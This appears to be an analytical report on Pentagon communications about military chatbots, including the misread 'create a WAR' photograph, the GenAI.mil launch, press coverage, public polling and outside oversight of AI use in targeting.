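Outsiders can't easily tell whether an office has followed these rules. *AI operations through GenAI.mil* (Burcham, 2026) presents a digital image of the Pentagon meant to show how the Department of the Air Force uses AI. The website files the image under "Art" and lists no camera, but the caption doesn't indicate how Burcham made it. The caption should have disclosed if a model generated the image, but no notice was required if an artist drew it with ordinary software.

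The department has a practical reason to keep real and fake pictures apart. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, complained in August 2026 of being "plagued" by his own staff's AI hijinks, and said outsiders probably couldn't have told the fakes from the real thing. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that he worried about people losing confidence in digital information generally. A press office that has published unlabelled fakes will have trouble convincing anyone that a genuine picture is real or that an embarrassing one is forged.

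AI editing can also falsify the text in a genuine photograph of a screen. Generative tools that sharpen or enlarge a picture work partly by estimating missing detail, so they can turn illegible letters into clear but wrong ones. Press officers must disclose their use of such a tool, but members of the public have no such duty and may circulate an enlarged version showing a prompt that nobody typed.

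## The July 2026 photograph of a prompt to "create a WAR"

In late July 2026 the Pentagon's technology office posted a photograph of a laptop running Google's Gemini. The prompt on the screen appeared to read "I NEED HELP BUILDING AN AGENT TO CREATE A WAR". An official later explained that a WAR is a Weekly Action Report and that a Navy officer had been automating office paperwork.

### The training session and the post

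The photograph came from a training session on 21 July at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam in Hawaii. The fullest account is *‘যুদ্ধ কী করে বাঁধাতে হবে’— এবারে এআইয়ের সাহায্য নিচ্ছে পেন্টাগন?*, which the Bangladeshi daily Naya Diganta published on 1 August. The headline means roughly "'How to start a war': is the Pentagon now getting help from AI?" The newspaper took its facts from Newsweek and added commentary hostile to the Pentagon. The article is a poor guide to the department's motives, but it is more believable on details that help the department, because a hostile writer had no reason to invent them.

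An AI task force ran the session, which produced more than 20 custom agents to make the daily work of Navy staff easier. This was probably the GenAI.mil Task Force, which places technical experts in military units. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes an earlier visit to Army units at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Emil Michael's research and engineering office publicized that visit on LinkedIn, saying it would cut workflows from days to minutes, so a post about the Hawaii session was routine.

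The technology office published the photograph on Monday 27 July, according to International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* (2026). That was six days after the session, so there was plenty of time to notice the prompt.

The exact caption is hard to establish because the Hawaii picture doesn't seem to have a public record. Naya Diganta paraphrases the caption as saying that the initiative was removing technical barriers and helping the department become more precise and effective. Official pictures often have a public record. The one for DVIDS's *GenAI Excite Day* (2026), a set of 73 images from a Pentagon event on 10 March, gives the dates the picture was taken and posted, and its caption explains what visitors could do at each of three computer stations. A similar record for the Hawaii picture might show who took it and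 whether the original frame included the whole prompt.

### The reaction and the official explanation

Many X users asked why anyone was telling an AI to start or plan a war. Many others guessed that WAR was an abbreviation, based on how the military works. Nobody has published a count of either group, and some of the alarmed posts were presumably jokes.

The headline in International Business Times UK accused the department of asking a chatbot to help "Generate a War". The article quotes the prompt as "create", so the headline misquoted it. The headline also used the word "caught", although the department had published the picture itself. The page's share buttons used a milder headline, which quoted the prompt correctly and said it had raised eyebrows.

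An unnamed defence official told Newsweek that WAR stood for Weekly Action Report, a standard document in which offices across the department summarise their accomplishments. According to Naya Diganta, the official also named the person at the laptop, a Navy lieutenant commander who was building the agent for their own office.

This explanation is almost certainly true. Staff had already built 100,000 agents by April (DefenseScoop, 2026), so one more for a weekly report would not have been unusual. In June, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) described officials openly praising the same kind of work. GenAI.mil is for unclassified material, so staff planning a real war would be using a different network. The wording also fits a report better, because people usually start or wage a war but create a document. Other US government offices use "WAR"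 to mean "weekly activity report".

### Why so many people misread it

The photograph caused trouble mainly because the officer abbreviated "weekly action report" to "WAR" without explanation. Nothing else in the picture would have caused trouble on its own.

The whole prompt was in capitals, which hid the best clue that "WAR" was an abbreviation. In normal type it would have read "I need help building an agent to create a WAR", and more viewers would have suspected that the last word stood for something.

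The visible text also stopped at a point where it was easy to misread. Naya Diganta prints the prompt with an ellipsis after "WAR", which suggests that the sentence continued. The missing words may have been routine, such as "for my office from these notes".

The word "agent" was another problem, because someone who doesn't follow AI may take it to mean a spy, and spies who create wars are familiar from films. In the official story about the Tinker workshop, held two days after the Hawaii session, Highland avoided this confusion by calling agents "narrow, task-specific assistants".

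The post came from the "Department of War", the department's newer name, which made it easier to take the prompt literally. Hegseth had also called the tool, GenAI.mil, "the future of American warfare" when he launched it in December 2025, according to 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*. A viewer who remembered only that slogan had some reason to expect a prompt about war.

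A real war was also in the news. In March, Fortune (2026) interviewed Jones, a Newcastle University lecturer on war and conflict, about the strikes on Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Jones said they would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without AI. People who had read such reports had reason to worry about a military chatbot. In September, Lillis and Cohen revealed the false report about the Chinese ship, which confirmed that the danger was real, even though this photograph didn't show it.

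The caption could have prevented the confusion by saying what the agent did, but it apparently only praised efficiency. The same technology office had done better in March, when the Department of War illustrated its launch of Agent Designer with everyday paperwork. In December 2025, an official story from Joint Base San Antonio quoted a complete prompt that was dull but could not be mistaken for an order to attack someone. It asked how the chatbot would help the department achieve its mission, and the story included the answer.

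### A caption that would have prevented it

The caption on the photograph that Patterson took at the same base in April works as a model. One for the July picture could follow the same pattern:

> A Navy officer builds an AI assistant to draft a Weekly Action Report (WAR) at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam, Hawaii, July 21, 2026. A WAR summarizes an office's work. The officer will check each draft before sending it.

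This caption has 218 characters, within X's 280-character limit for a standard post. It spells out the abbreviation and keeps the letters beside it so viewers can match the caption to the screen. "Assistant" replaces "agent". The second sentence answers the next question a worried reader might ask, but it belongs only if it is true.

The officer could also have spelled out "WAR" in the prompt before the photographer took the picture, in case people shared it without its caption. This would have taken a few seconds, and the picture would still have been an honest record of the work because the request would have been the same.

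Some people would have joked about the picture even with the better caption. But a reporter who looked up the original post would have found the explanation there, and the story would have been much harder to write.

### How well the department answered

The post appeared on 27 July, and Naya Diganta had reported Newsweek's account of the department's explanation by 1 August, so the official responded within five days. That is a reasonable time for a magazine inquiry but slow for X, where most people who saw the picture in the first few hours had probably stopped paying attention by then.

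The official's main explanation, that "WAR" stood for "Weekly Action Report", was clear. However, Newsweek's summary of the official's account called the officer a "warfighter". This is the department's usual word for its service members, but it was a clumsy choice when the point was that the picture had nothing to do with war. The official could also have released the rest of the prompt or the finished agent, but there is no sign that the official did so.

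The answer's main weakness was that it went to a magazine, so people who saw only the picture on X may never have heard it. It is unclear whether the technology office posted the explanation itself, changed the caption or removed the picture. Naya Diganta mentions none of these.

Officials responded better to a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023. Shares fell briefly as it spread. A Pentagon spokesman called it "a false report" and said nobody had attacked the building, according to a report by the news agency AFP carried by SpaceWar. The fire department in Arlington, Virginia, posted on social media that there had been no explosion. Denying a fake is easier than explaining a genuine picture, but the technology office could still have copied the fire department's method. The department knew the facts at first hand and gave them directly to people on social media, where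 the fake was spreading.

### The explanation as a "cover-up"

Naya Diganta reported the official's explanation in detail and at one point described the episode as confusion on social media. It then objected that the official had given no strong evidence, and presented the explanation as an attempt to hide something. The article ended with a Bangla idiom about covering a fish with greens, which it applied to the Pentagon and President Trump. According to its summary, experienced people see signs of a deep military plot.

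The complaint about evidence is fair. The plot is not believable, because someone would have to plan a war with office software in a training class, and the department would then have to publish a photograph of it. The article's suspicion really rests on the fighting with Iran and Trump's contradictory statements. It is also careless with numbers, saying that the department's AI projects are for more than 300,000 troops, about a tenth of the three million people the department usually cites.

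Translation into Bangla made the misreading harder to correct. The article reproduces the English prompt but also translates "WAR" as the ordinary Bangla word for war, which isn't an abbreviation. Bangla script also has no capital letters, so a reader who knows no English has to rely on the official's statement that the three letters could mean a report.

No caption would have satisfied a newspaper that already distrusted the Pentagon this much. But an explanation published with the picture can't look like an excuse invented after the complaints began.

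### Was it worth the fuss?

There is a strong case that the affair was trivial. The picture revealed no known secret, the officer did nothing wrong, and drafting a weekly report is one of the more sensible uses of a chatbot. Many people on X worked out what "WAR" meant without help, but headlines then made the office abbreviation sound scandalous.

There is also no evidence of lasting harm. Nobody has published a poll showing that the picture changed anyone's opinion of military AI.

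The post did little harm. The technology office had wanted to publicize more than 20 useful agents, but the coverage was mostly about one word, and Naya Diganta does not describe any of the other agents. The post also gave the newspaper a genuine Pentagon picture to illustrate an otherwise unsupported accusation. A base that made the same mistake would have little to fear, but it could avoid even this harm by writing out the three words that "WAR" stands for.

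### How to answer when people misread a picture

The office should first decide whether to respond at all. If only a few dozen people are joking about a picture, a formal statement may spread the joke to thousands more. Once reporters call or many people seem sincerely worried, the office should respond, because otherwise people outside it will explain the picture instead.

Before replying, someone should ask the person in the picture what the full prompt was and what the chatbot produced. This may take only one phone call and is worth a short delay, because a wrong explanation would do more damage than the picture.

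The office should then reply under the original post, where people who find the picture are most likely to see the answer. For the Hawaii photograph, it could have written:

> WAR means Weekly Action Report, and we should have spelled it out. A Navy officer was building an AI assistant to draft the report from the office's notes. The full prompt is below.

A reviewer would have to clear the full prompt before the office could publish it. If part of it is sensitive, the office could publish a blank report template instead, which would at least show the kind of document the agent was meant to produce. Publishing either one would have answered the complaint about missing evidence better than an unnamed official's word.

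A named spokesperson should give reporters the same explanation, and the office should add it to the caption of any copy of the picture it controls. The office should normally leave the picture up. The department's social media policy gives no clear ground for removing an accurate picture just because it is awkward, other people will already have saved copies, and a sudden deletion would encourage talk of a cover-up. The reply can be good-humoured, but it should not joke about starting wars while US forces are in combat.

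## Announcing chatbot use in speeches and press releases

The department's public statements about chatbots have embarrassed it, even though a press office chooses every word of its announcements and is more likely to overlook a prompt in the corner of a photograph. The department exaggerated what GenAI.mil was for, and within days of the launch users had published an awkward answer from the new chatbot. Two months earlier, a general's loose remark to reporters had led to headlines about ChatGPT and military decisions.

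### The launch of GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 Hegseth introduced GenAI.mil in a video on X as "the future of American warfare" and promised to make US forces "more lethal than ever before". His examples of its use were research, formatting documents and analysing video or images. 404 Media called this "office work, basically", which is a little dismissive because image analysis can be serious military work.

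The Department of War's press release is about 500 words long. It uses some form of the word "dominate" six times and contains no instruction for users to check the chatbot's answers.

A technical claim in the same release could do more harm than the slogans about dominance, which probably mislead few people. The department said it had connected the chatbot to Google Search "to ensure outputs are reliable". A defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* disagreed, saying that the tool drew on stored web pages by default, which was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". That goes too far, since a search often improves an answer about a public subject, but the official had a point about work that needs verifiable sources. Users could switch the web pages off, but nobody had taught them to look for the setting. Anyone who believed the department's claim had less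 reason to look for it or to check the answer.

Staff logged in to find a pop-up inviting them to use the tool, with the line "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. Some suspected a cybersecurity test, according to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, an official article. Their suspicion was reasonable, because an unexpected message with a slogan and a link looks just like the fake ones that security offices send to test people. An e-mail from Hegseth and posters around the Pentagon confirmed that the pop-up was real. A notice from each office's own IT staff the day before would have prevented the confusion.

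Lopez also mentions that the tool reminds users to double-check everything. In the next sentence, Lopez claims that Hegseth "provided that validation", then quotes him praising the tool. Praise from a defence secretary doesn't validate a chatbot's answers.

The heavy promotion put some people off. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that the tool had "literally been shoved into our face", and decided not to use it until someone explained which tasks it was for. Others liked the tool, including an infantry corporal who wrote his company's standard procedures with its help and won praise from his superiors. The release had promised free training, and the official article gave a web address for it, but more than a week later people still told DefenseScoop they had seen no formal training.

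### The chatbot's answer about shipwreck survivors

In September 2025 US forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs, then struck again and killed two survivors. By the time GenAI.mil opened, the second strike was a political scandal, and the administration was defending it as lawful.

Soon after the launch, someone posted a screenshot on Reddit's Air Force forum in which a user asked the chatbot to pretend the user was a commander who had ordered the same two strikes, and to say whether any of this broke department policy. According to Wilkins in *Strike One*, the chatbot answered yes. It called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal" and added that a service member would have to disobey it.

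The chatbot very probably did produce answers like the one in the screenshot. A screenshot is easy to fake, but the news site Straight Arrow News asked a military source with access to the portal, who got a similar answer. Nobody has publicly identified the person who posted the screenshot, and two answers don't show how often the chatbot would repeat the judgement.

The retellings claimed more than the evidence supported. The headline on Wilkins's article says the AI told personnel that Hegseth's strike "Was Completely Illegal", and Above the Law's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* says it flagged his "War Crimes". The user had asked about an imaginary commander and chose which facts to include. A user who described the survivors as still fighting might have received a different answer.

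The chatbot's answer was sound, given the facts supplied. The department's Law of War Manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, so the chatbot was probably repeating official policy.

The department could not have cleared this answer in advance, because it had just invited three million people to type in anything they liked. It would have been better to prepare a statement for reporters, for example that a chatbot's answer is not legal advice and that commanders should ask a military lawyer. That would be true of any answer the chatbot produced. Blocking questions about the law of war would have been a bad remedy, because soldiers need to know the rule and a leaked refusal would have looked worse than the answer did.

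### What General Taylor said

Major General William Taylor, the acting commander of US Army forces in South Korea, met a small group of reporters at a conference in Washington on 13 October 2025. Many later articles say he used ChatGPT to make decisions. They trace back to Business Insider's *Even top generals are looking to AI chatbots for answers*, but DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* is also a first-hand report and quotes him at length.

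"Chat and I are really close lately," Taylor said. DefenseScoop took "Chat" as slang for any chatbot. He said he was "trying to build models to help all of us" with decision-making, especially "personal decisions" that also affect his organisation and its readiness. "Models" could mean software or just ways of thinking through a problem. In the remarks DefenseScoop printed, he did not name ChatGPT or any decision a chatbot had helped him make.

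Other outlets made the remark more definite. Ars Technica had the most careful headline, and Slashdot's *Army General Says He's Using AI To Improve 'Decision-Making'* reproduces it. Futurism's *Fire When Ready* inserted a product name into the quotation, and *US general uses ChatGPT to make military decisions* (Minion, 2025) dropped all the qualifications.

| Outlet | Wording | Change from what Taylor said |
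|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | "Even top generals are looking to AI chatbots for answers" | One general becomes several |
| Slashdot | "Using AI To Improve 'Decision-Making'" | Almost none |
| Futurism | "Chat[GPT] and I" | Adds a product he didn't name |
| Minion | "uses ChatGPT to make military decisions" | Adds the product, and "personal" decisions become military ones |

The Army replied the following week. According to The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, a spokesman said Taylor did not use AI tools for personnel, operational or command decisions, and had only been learning and exploring. The spokesman confirmed that Taylor had tried both publicly available and Army-approved tools, but didn't answer when asked whether "Chat" meant ChatGPT.

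The denial does not rule out AI influencing commanders' decisions. Taylor had also said that his command was "regularly using" AI to predict its supply needs. If a commander sends fuel where the software predicts a shortage, the software has influenced the commander's decision.

The reporters could hardly have quoted Taylor's exact meaning, because he hadn't given one. He could have said something like this:

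> My staff uses AI to help predict what supplies we'll need. I've been trying out chatbots myself to see how they work. I don't use them to make decisions about operations or people.

It is duller than "Chat and I", but it would have left little to correct.

### How OpenAI's customers reacted

There is no sign that the launch, the boat-strike answer or Taylor's remark did the department any measurable harm. Its suppliers have faced a stronger reaction, and there are figures for some of it.

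On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to provide its models for classified military work, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the Department of War's terms. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app were 295% higher on Saturday than on Friday. One-star reviews rose by 775%. The figures are estimates from Sensor Tower, an app analytics company.

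Lee gives no number of uninstalls, so those percentages could describe a small group or a very large one. The number of people using the app is more informative. It fell by 13% in the US on the Saturday, though some of that was probably the usual weekend dip, because Lee also puts daily users only 2% below the previous week. ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Anthropic's Claude. The figures end on 3 March, so they can't show how many people came back.

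Claude benefited from the dispute. It reached first place in US app downloads that Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). But some new users were curious about a company in the news and others were angry with OpenAI, and download rankings don't show how many were in each group. Claude had also been climbing for weeks. Lee's rankings put it at 124th on 28 January, and it had risen most of the way to first by 22 February, before OpenAI made its deal.

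In a memo reported in Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that its deal with the Pentagon "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Besides making what sounds like an apology for bad publicity, the company changed the contract. The original text, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to leave room for more limited monitoring. An addition on 2 March prohibited intentional domestic surveillance and specifically covered personal data bought from companies.

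Critics had therefore found a real gap in the policy that better wording in the announcement would not have closed. The timing made matters worse, since OpenAI appeared to be profiting from a rival's punishment. Altman had publicly supported that rival's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote on X that the new terms were a significant improvement regarding surveillance but did not address autonomous weapons.

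OpenAI's staff were divided. Many signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it".

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, points out that only existing union members voted. Neither Nolan nor the union says how many people took part, so readers can't tell from the 98% how most of the laboratory's staff felt.

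Management refused voluntary recognition later that month but offered talks through ACAS, a public body that mediates workplace disputes (Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026)). The talks did not satisfy the unions. On 12 November the unions asked the government's Central Arbitration Committee to trigger a ballot, according to a WIRED report that Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises. Google maintained that it had acted in good faith. At the start of December the ballot of about 1,200 staff had not yet taken place.

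The workers want Google to stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries and to restore a promise, dropped in February 2025, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. They also want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. These demands have almost nothing to do with how anyone describes chatbots. Two organisers told Steinhorn (2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*) that much of the campaign began with concern about Gaza. More tactful press releases would not have kept one engineer, Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October, before the ballot, over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

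### What the polls asked

Opinion polls that might show whether the public is turning against military AI have mostly asked about weapons and the limits that companies set. A Gallup poll from spring 2025, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), asked about weapons. Morning Consult ran two polls in early 2026, one for a technology think tank (ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026)) and the other for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards (ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026)). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers registered voters only.

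| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 25 April to 5 May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| Same poll | Same | What if other countries develop them first? | 53% support |
| ITIF, 25 February 2026 | 1,976 adults | Should the US research or deploy AI-controlled weapons? | 49% research only, 21% deploy |
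| ARI, 6 to 8 March 2026 | 2,200 adults | Should decisions on lethal force "involve meaningful human judgment"? | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
| Same poll | Same | Should AI weapons "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill? | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
| Change Research, 8 to 12 March 2026 | 1,541 registered voters | May AI companies limit military use of their products? | More say yes than no |

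The wording of a poll question matters a great deal. Mentioning a foreign rival in Gallup's question raised support by 14 points. In the ARI poll, 11% rejected human judgement in the first question, but 29% accepted machines that decide on their own to kill in the second. That 18-point gap is much larger than the poll's two-point margin of error, so some people must have given answers that are hard to reconcile. Perhaps they read "ever" as allowing for a rare emergency, or were clicking through quickly.

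The March polls also came during the first two weeks of the war with Iran and at the height of the argument over Anthropic. YouGov (2026) found in the same week that 47% of Americans expected AI to be mostly or entirely bad for society, while 16% expected it to be good. People who expect AI to be bad for society might dislike a military chatbot no matter how modestly the Pentagon described it.

To measure the effect of publicity, researchers could show the launch release to one random group and a plain version to another, then ask both how far they trust the military to use AI. Suppose about half of each group would normally express trust. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

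2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people.

That is an ordinary size for a national poll, and the department could easily afford one. Nobody has yet run such a test, so the evidence of harm from the publicity itself is mainly jokes, hostile headlines and irritation among a few staff.

### The department's case for publicity

The best argument for heavy publicity is that it brings in users. Michael, the technology chief, said that before GenAI.mil people didn't know where to find an approved tool or what they could use it for, "so we just blew through that" (TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*). Within two months, DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million users. The posters can't account for all of them, because staff received desktop access and an order from Hegseth at the same time. But some people told DefenseScoop that the advertising had made more staff aware of GenAI.mil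 than of the older military chatbots.

This also has a security benefit, because some of the new users had previously done military paperwork on public chatbots. A silly poster is useful if it moves them to an approved system. But it needs to name the tool and give the rules for using it, which it can do without mentioning warfare.

The argument about deterrence is weaker. Michael said at the launch that there was "no prize for second place" in the race for AI, and the release presented the portal as part of restoring deterrence. A capability can deter a rival only if the rival believes in it, so some display makes sense for a new missile or a working battle-management system. But helping American staff format documents faster seems unlikely to make China hesitate over Taiwan. Exaggeration may even backfire. Gallup found that Americans grow keener on AI weapons when they hear that other countries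 are building them, and people in those countries may well react to American boasts in the same way.

Taxpayers have a stronger claim to know what they are getting from the tools, because the department's 2025 contracts with four AI companies are worth up to $800 million in total. But the launch release mentions only that training is free, and doesn't give the portal's price or any measure of whether it works.

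Later announcements varied in how plainly they described the chatbots. In August 2026 the department described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", while OpenAI's head of government business said more plainly that it would make unclassified work more efficient (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). According to the Grok announcement, forces would "execute missions faster and with greater precision", but the examples given were market research and supply-chain management. Lopez, writing for the department's own news service, avoided such promotional language and reported that the department had increased its AI offerings by adding versions of Grok and ChatGPT.

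### Rewriting the launch announcement

The December release ends by promising "a new era of operational dominance, where every warfighter wields frontier AI". A reader who finishes it still doesn't know what a supply clerk may type into the thing on Monday morning. A plainer version could read:

> The Department of War today opened GenAI.mil, a website where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use Gemini for Government, an AI chatbot made by Google. They can use it on the unclassified network to research questions, draft and format documents, and analyse images. They may enter controlled unclassified information, but not classified information or personal data. The chatbot makes mistakes, even when it searches the web, so users must check its answers against the original sources before relying on them. Whoever signs a document is responsible for its contents. The site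 offers free training.

This version is about a fifth as long as the original. It keeps the facts that staff and taxpayers need, and a journalist would struggle to write a sinister headline from it. It uses "chatbot" instead of "frontier AI capabilities", and the tasks come from Hegseth's own video. It warns about mistakes instead of promising that Google Search would "ensure" reliable answers.

The sentence about personal data would have been the hardest to get approved. DefenseScoop reported at the launch that uploading such data was banned, but people were already using the portal for award packages and performance reviews, which contain a lot of it. Before publishing the plain version, someone would have had to find out whether those people were breaking the rules.

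## Overseeing military chatbot use from outside

People outside the department, such as congressional aides, inspectors and reporters, rarely see a real prompt and usually have to rely on official assurances. In the spring of 2026, for example, the military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without more detail.

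### Six questions to ask

| Question | Too vague | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | "Frontier AI" | The name and version, with the dates of use |
| Which network? | "A secure environment" | The Impact Level and the number of people with access |
| Which task? | "Supports targeting" | The exact step, with a sample prompt and reply |
| What checks? | "A human is in the loop" | Who compared which claims with which sources, and how long it took |
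| What logs? | "We monitor use" | What the office keeps, for how long, and who can search it |
| What errors? | "No major incidents" | How many outputs somebody examined, and how many were wrong |

An overseer who asks about errors needs to know how many outputs an office examined as well as how many errors it found, because an office that examined no outputs will also report no errors. Even a sample without serious errors doesn't rule them out. If a share p of all outputs contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if an inspector reads 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

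GenAI.mil handled about 180,000 agent sessions a week in spring 2026. If 1% of them were bad, that would be 1,800 bad sessions a week. Most of those would involve routine paperwork, so the inspector should take a separate sample from the uses where a mistake could hurt someone.

### The Stanley statement

The most specific official claim about a language model in combat came from a lawsuit over air pollution. On 15 June 2026, the Justice Department filed a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In the statement, quoted in The Debrief (2026), Stanley wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" (MSS is the Maven Smart System) had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 "distinct targets" within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He credited "the greatly increased operational efficiency" to the Grok Gov Model, a government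 version of xAI's chatbot.

Stanley's sworn statement is good evidence that by June the military was using a Grok model inside Maven for work that included targeting, because Stanley ran the office responsible for the department's AI and officials can be prosecuted for lying under oath. It is much weaker evidence about what Grok did during the 96 hours.

xAI's agreement to put Grok on classified systems became public on 23 February, five days before the war began. Until then, Claude had been the only model available there, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Stanley himself wrote that the initial certification for secret and top-secret networks takes "enormous resources". xAI may have done that work before signing, but Claude was still in use when the war started, and The Express Tribune (2026) reports that it was the first model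 to power Maven's targeting programme. Claude probably did much of the language-model work in those four days, though "frontier workflows" could refer to both models.

The "enabled" claim is also hard to test. Coalition air forces flew more than 2,000 sorties on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War without language models, though many were not strikes and the planners had months to prepare. To show what AI added in 2026, the department would have to say how many targets its staff had ready before the war and how many they could have prepared by hand.

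The total also doesn't show how many strikes hit their intended targets. If a US missile destroyed the school in Minab, as investigators thought likely, the total of 2,000 probably includes the school.

Some coverage went well beyond Stanley's words. The Debrief wrote that the chatbot itself had fired thousands of missiles. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* was more careful in its text, noting that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

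Stanley also said that Maven's users were processing nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, which he compared to as many as six million pages of text. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports this figure and notes that he did not explain how operators used Grok in combat. Token counts can mislead because the software may send the same background files to a model with every request. If each request included 100,000 tokens of files, two billion tokens a day would amount to only 20,000 requests a day.

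Of the details covered by the six questions, Stanley named a network, a very broad task and a model, but not the model's version. The published quotations contain nothing about checks, logs or errors.

### Why it appeared in a pollution case

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a related company in April 2026. It alleged that they were running 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. The turbines power data centres that xAI uses for Grok. The Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the lawsuit, partly on grounds of national security.

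Stanley made his statement to support that request. He argued that if the plant shut down, xAI would lose capacity to train future versions of Grok, and that this would impair the department's work. He therefore had reason to stress how much the military needed Grok and to leave out its mistakes and the contribution of a rival's model. He also wrote that xAI was one of three companies equipped to support critical operations on the secret and top-secret networks, so the department had two other companies equipped to do this.

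On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would allow it, the plaintiffs' lawyers report in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 30 October she also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case.

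She decided both matters on points of law, such as who may bring or end such a suit and whether the turbines count as "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-pollution plan, so nobody had to test what Stanley had written about Iran. Earlier in the dispute, xAI had also told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026)). xAI's statement isn't independent confirmation, because the company wants the same outcome as the government.

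### What a picture or press release can prove

An official picture with a public record is decent evidence of who was where, when, and what was on the screen. The July photograph of the "WAR" prompt shows that a Navy officer at a training session asked for help building an agent. It can't show whether this was a staged demonstration, whether the agent worked, whether the officer's colleagues ever used it, or whether anyone checked its reports.

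A press release is mainly evidence that the department was willing to make a claim in public, but an inspector can hold the department to that claim. When the department launched Agent Network in June, it said the system would not select or strike targets by itself. An inspector with the right clearance could check this by examining the software's permissions and what an officer must do between receiving an option and ordering a strike.

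### Letters, hearings and audits

Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Hegseth ten questions on 6 July and asked for answers by 20 July (Warren 2026). She requested the full contracts with the eight companies that had agreed in May to supply AI for classified networks, and asked whether any of them had received terms that the department refused Anthropic. She also asked whether the department used AI in target selection "at any stage", how it validated the results, and how it compared the accuracy of different companies' models.

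She complained that the department had offered only the amount of use as evidence of success. Her complaint is fair, because the announcement she was responding to gave the number of users and prompts but no measure of quality.

Stanley had answered part of the targeting question three weeks earlier in the Mississippi court. The question about validation is the best of the ten, because a proper reply would have to describe a procedure. The weakest is whether the department uses AI "without human oversight or control", because an official could truthfully answer "no" even if someone only glanced at the output.

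A letter from one senator has no legal force, but a committee can issue a subpoena and take classified evidence behind closed doors. Senator Warren wrote that the department had provided no details after earlier requests from Congress, including her own letter in March. Her office would be the first place to ask what arrived by 20 July.

A hearing works better if the committee already knows which documents to demand, and the litigation over Anthropic has helped with this. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin recorded that the department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its replies with a baseline and with human answers. An official can easily evade a question about whether AI is safe, but will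 find it harder to evade a request for those test results, which are presumably on file.

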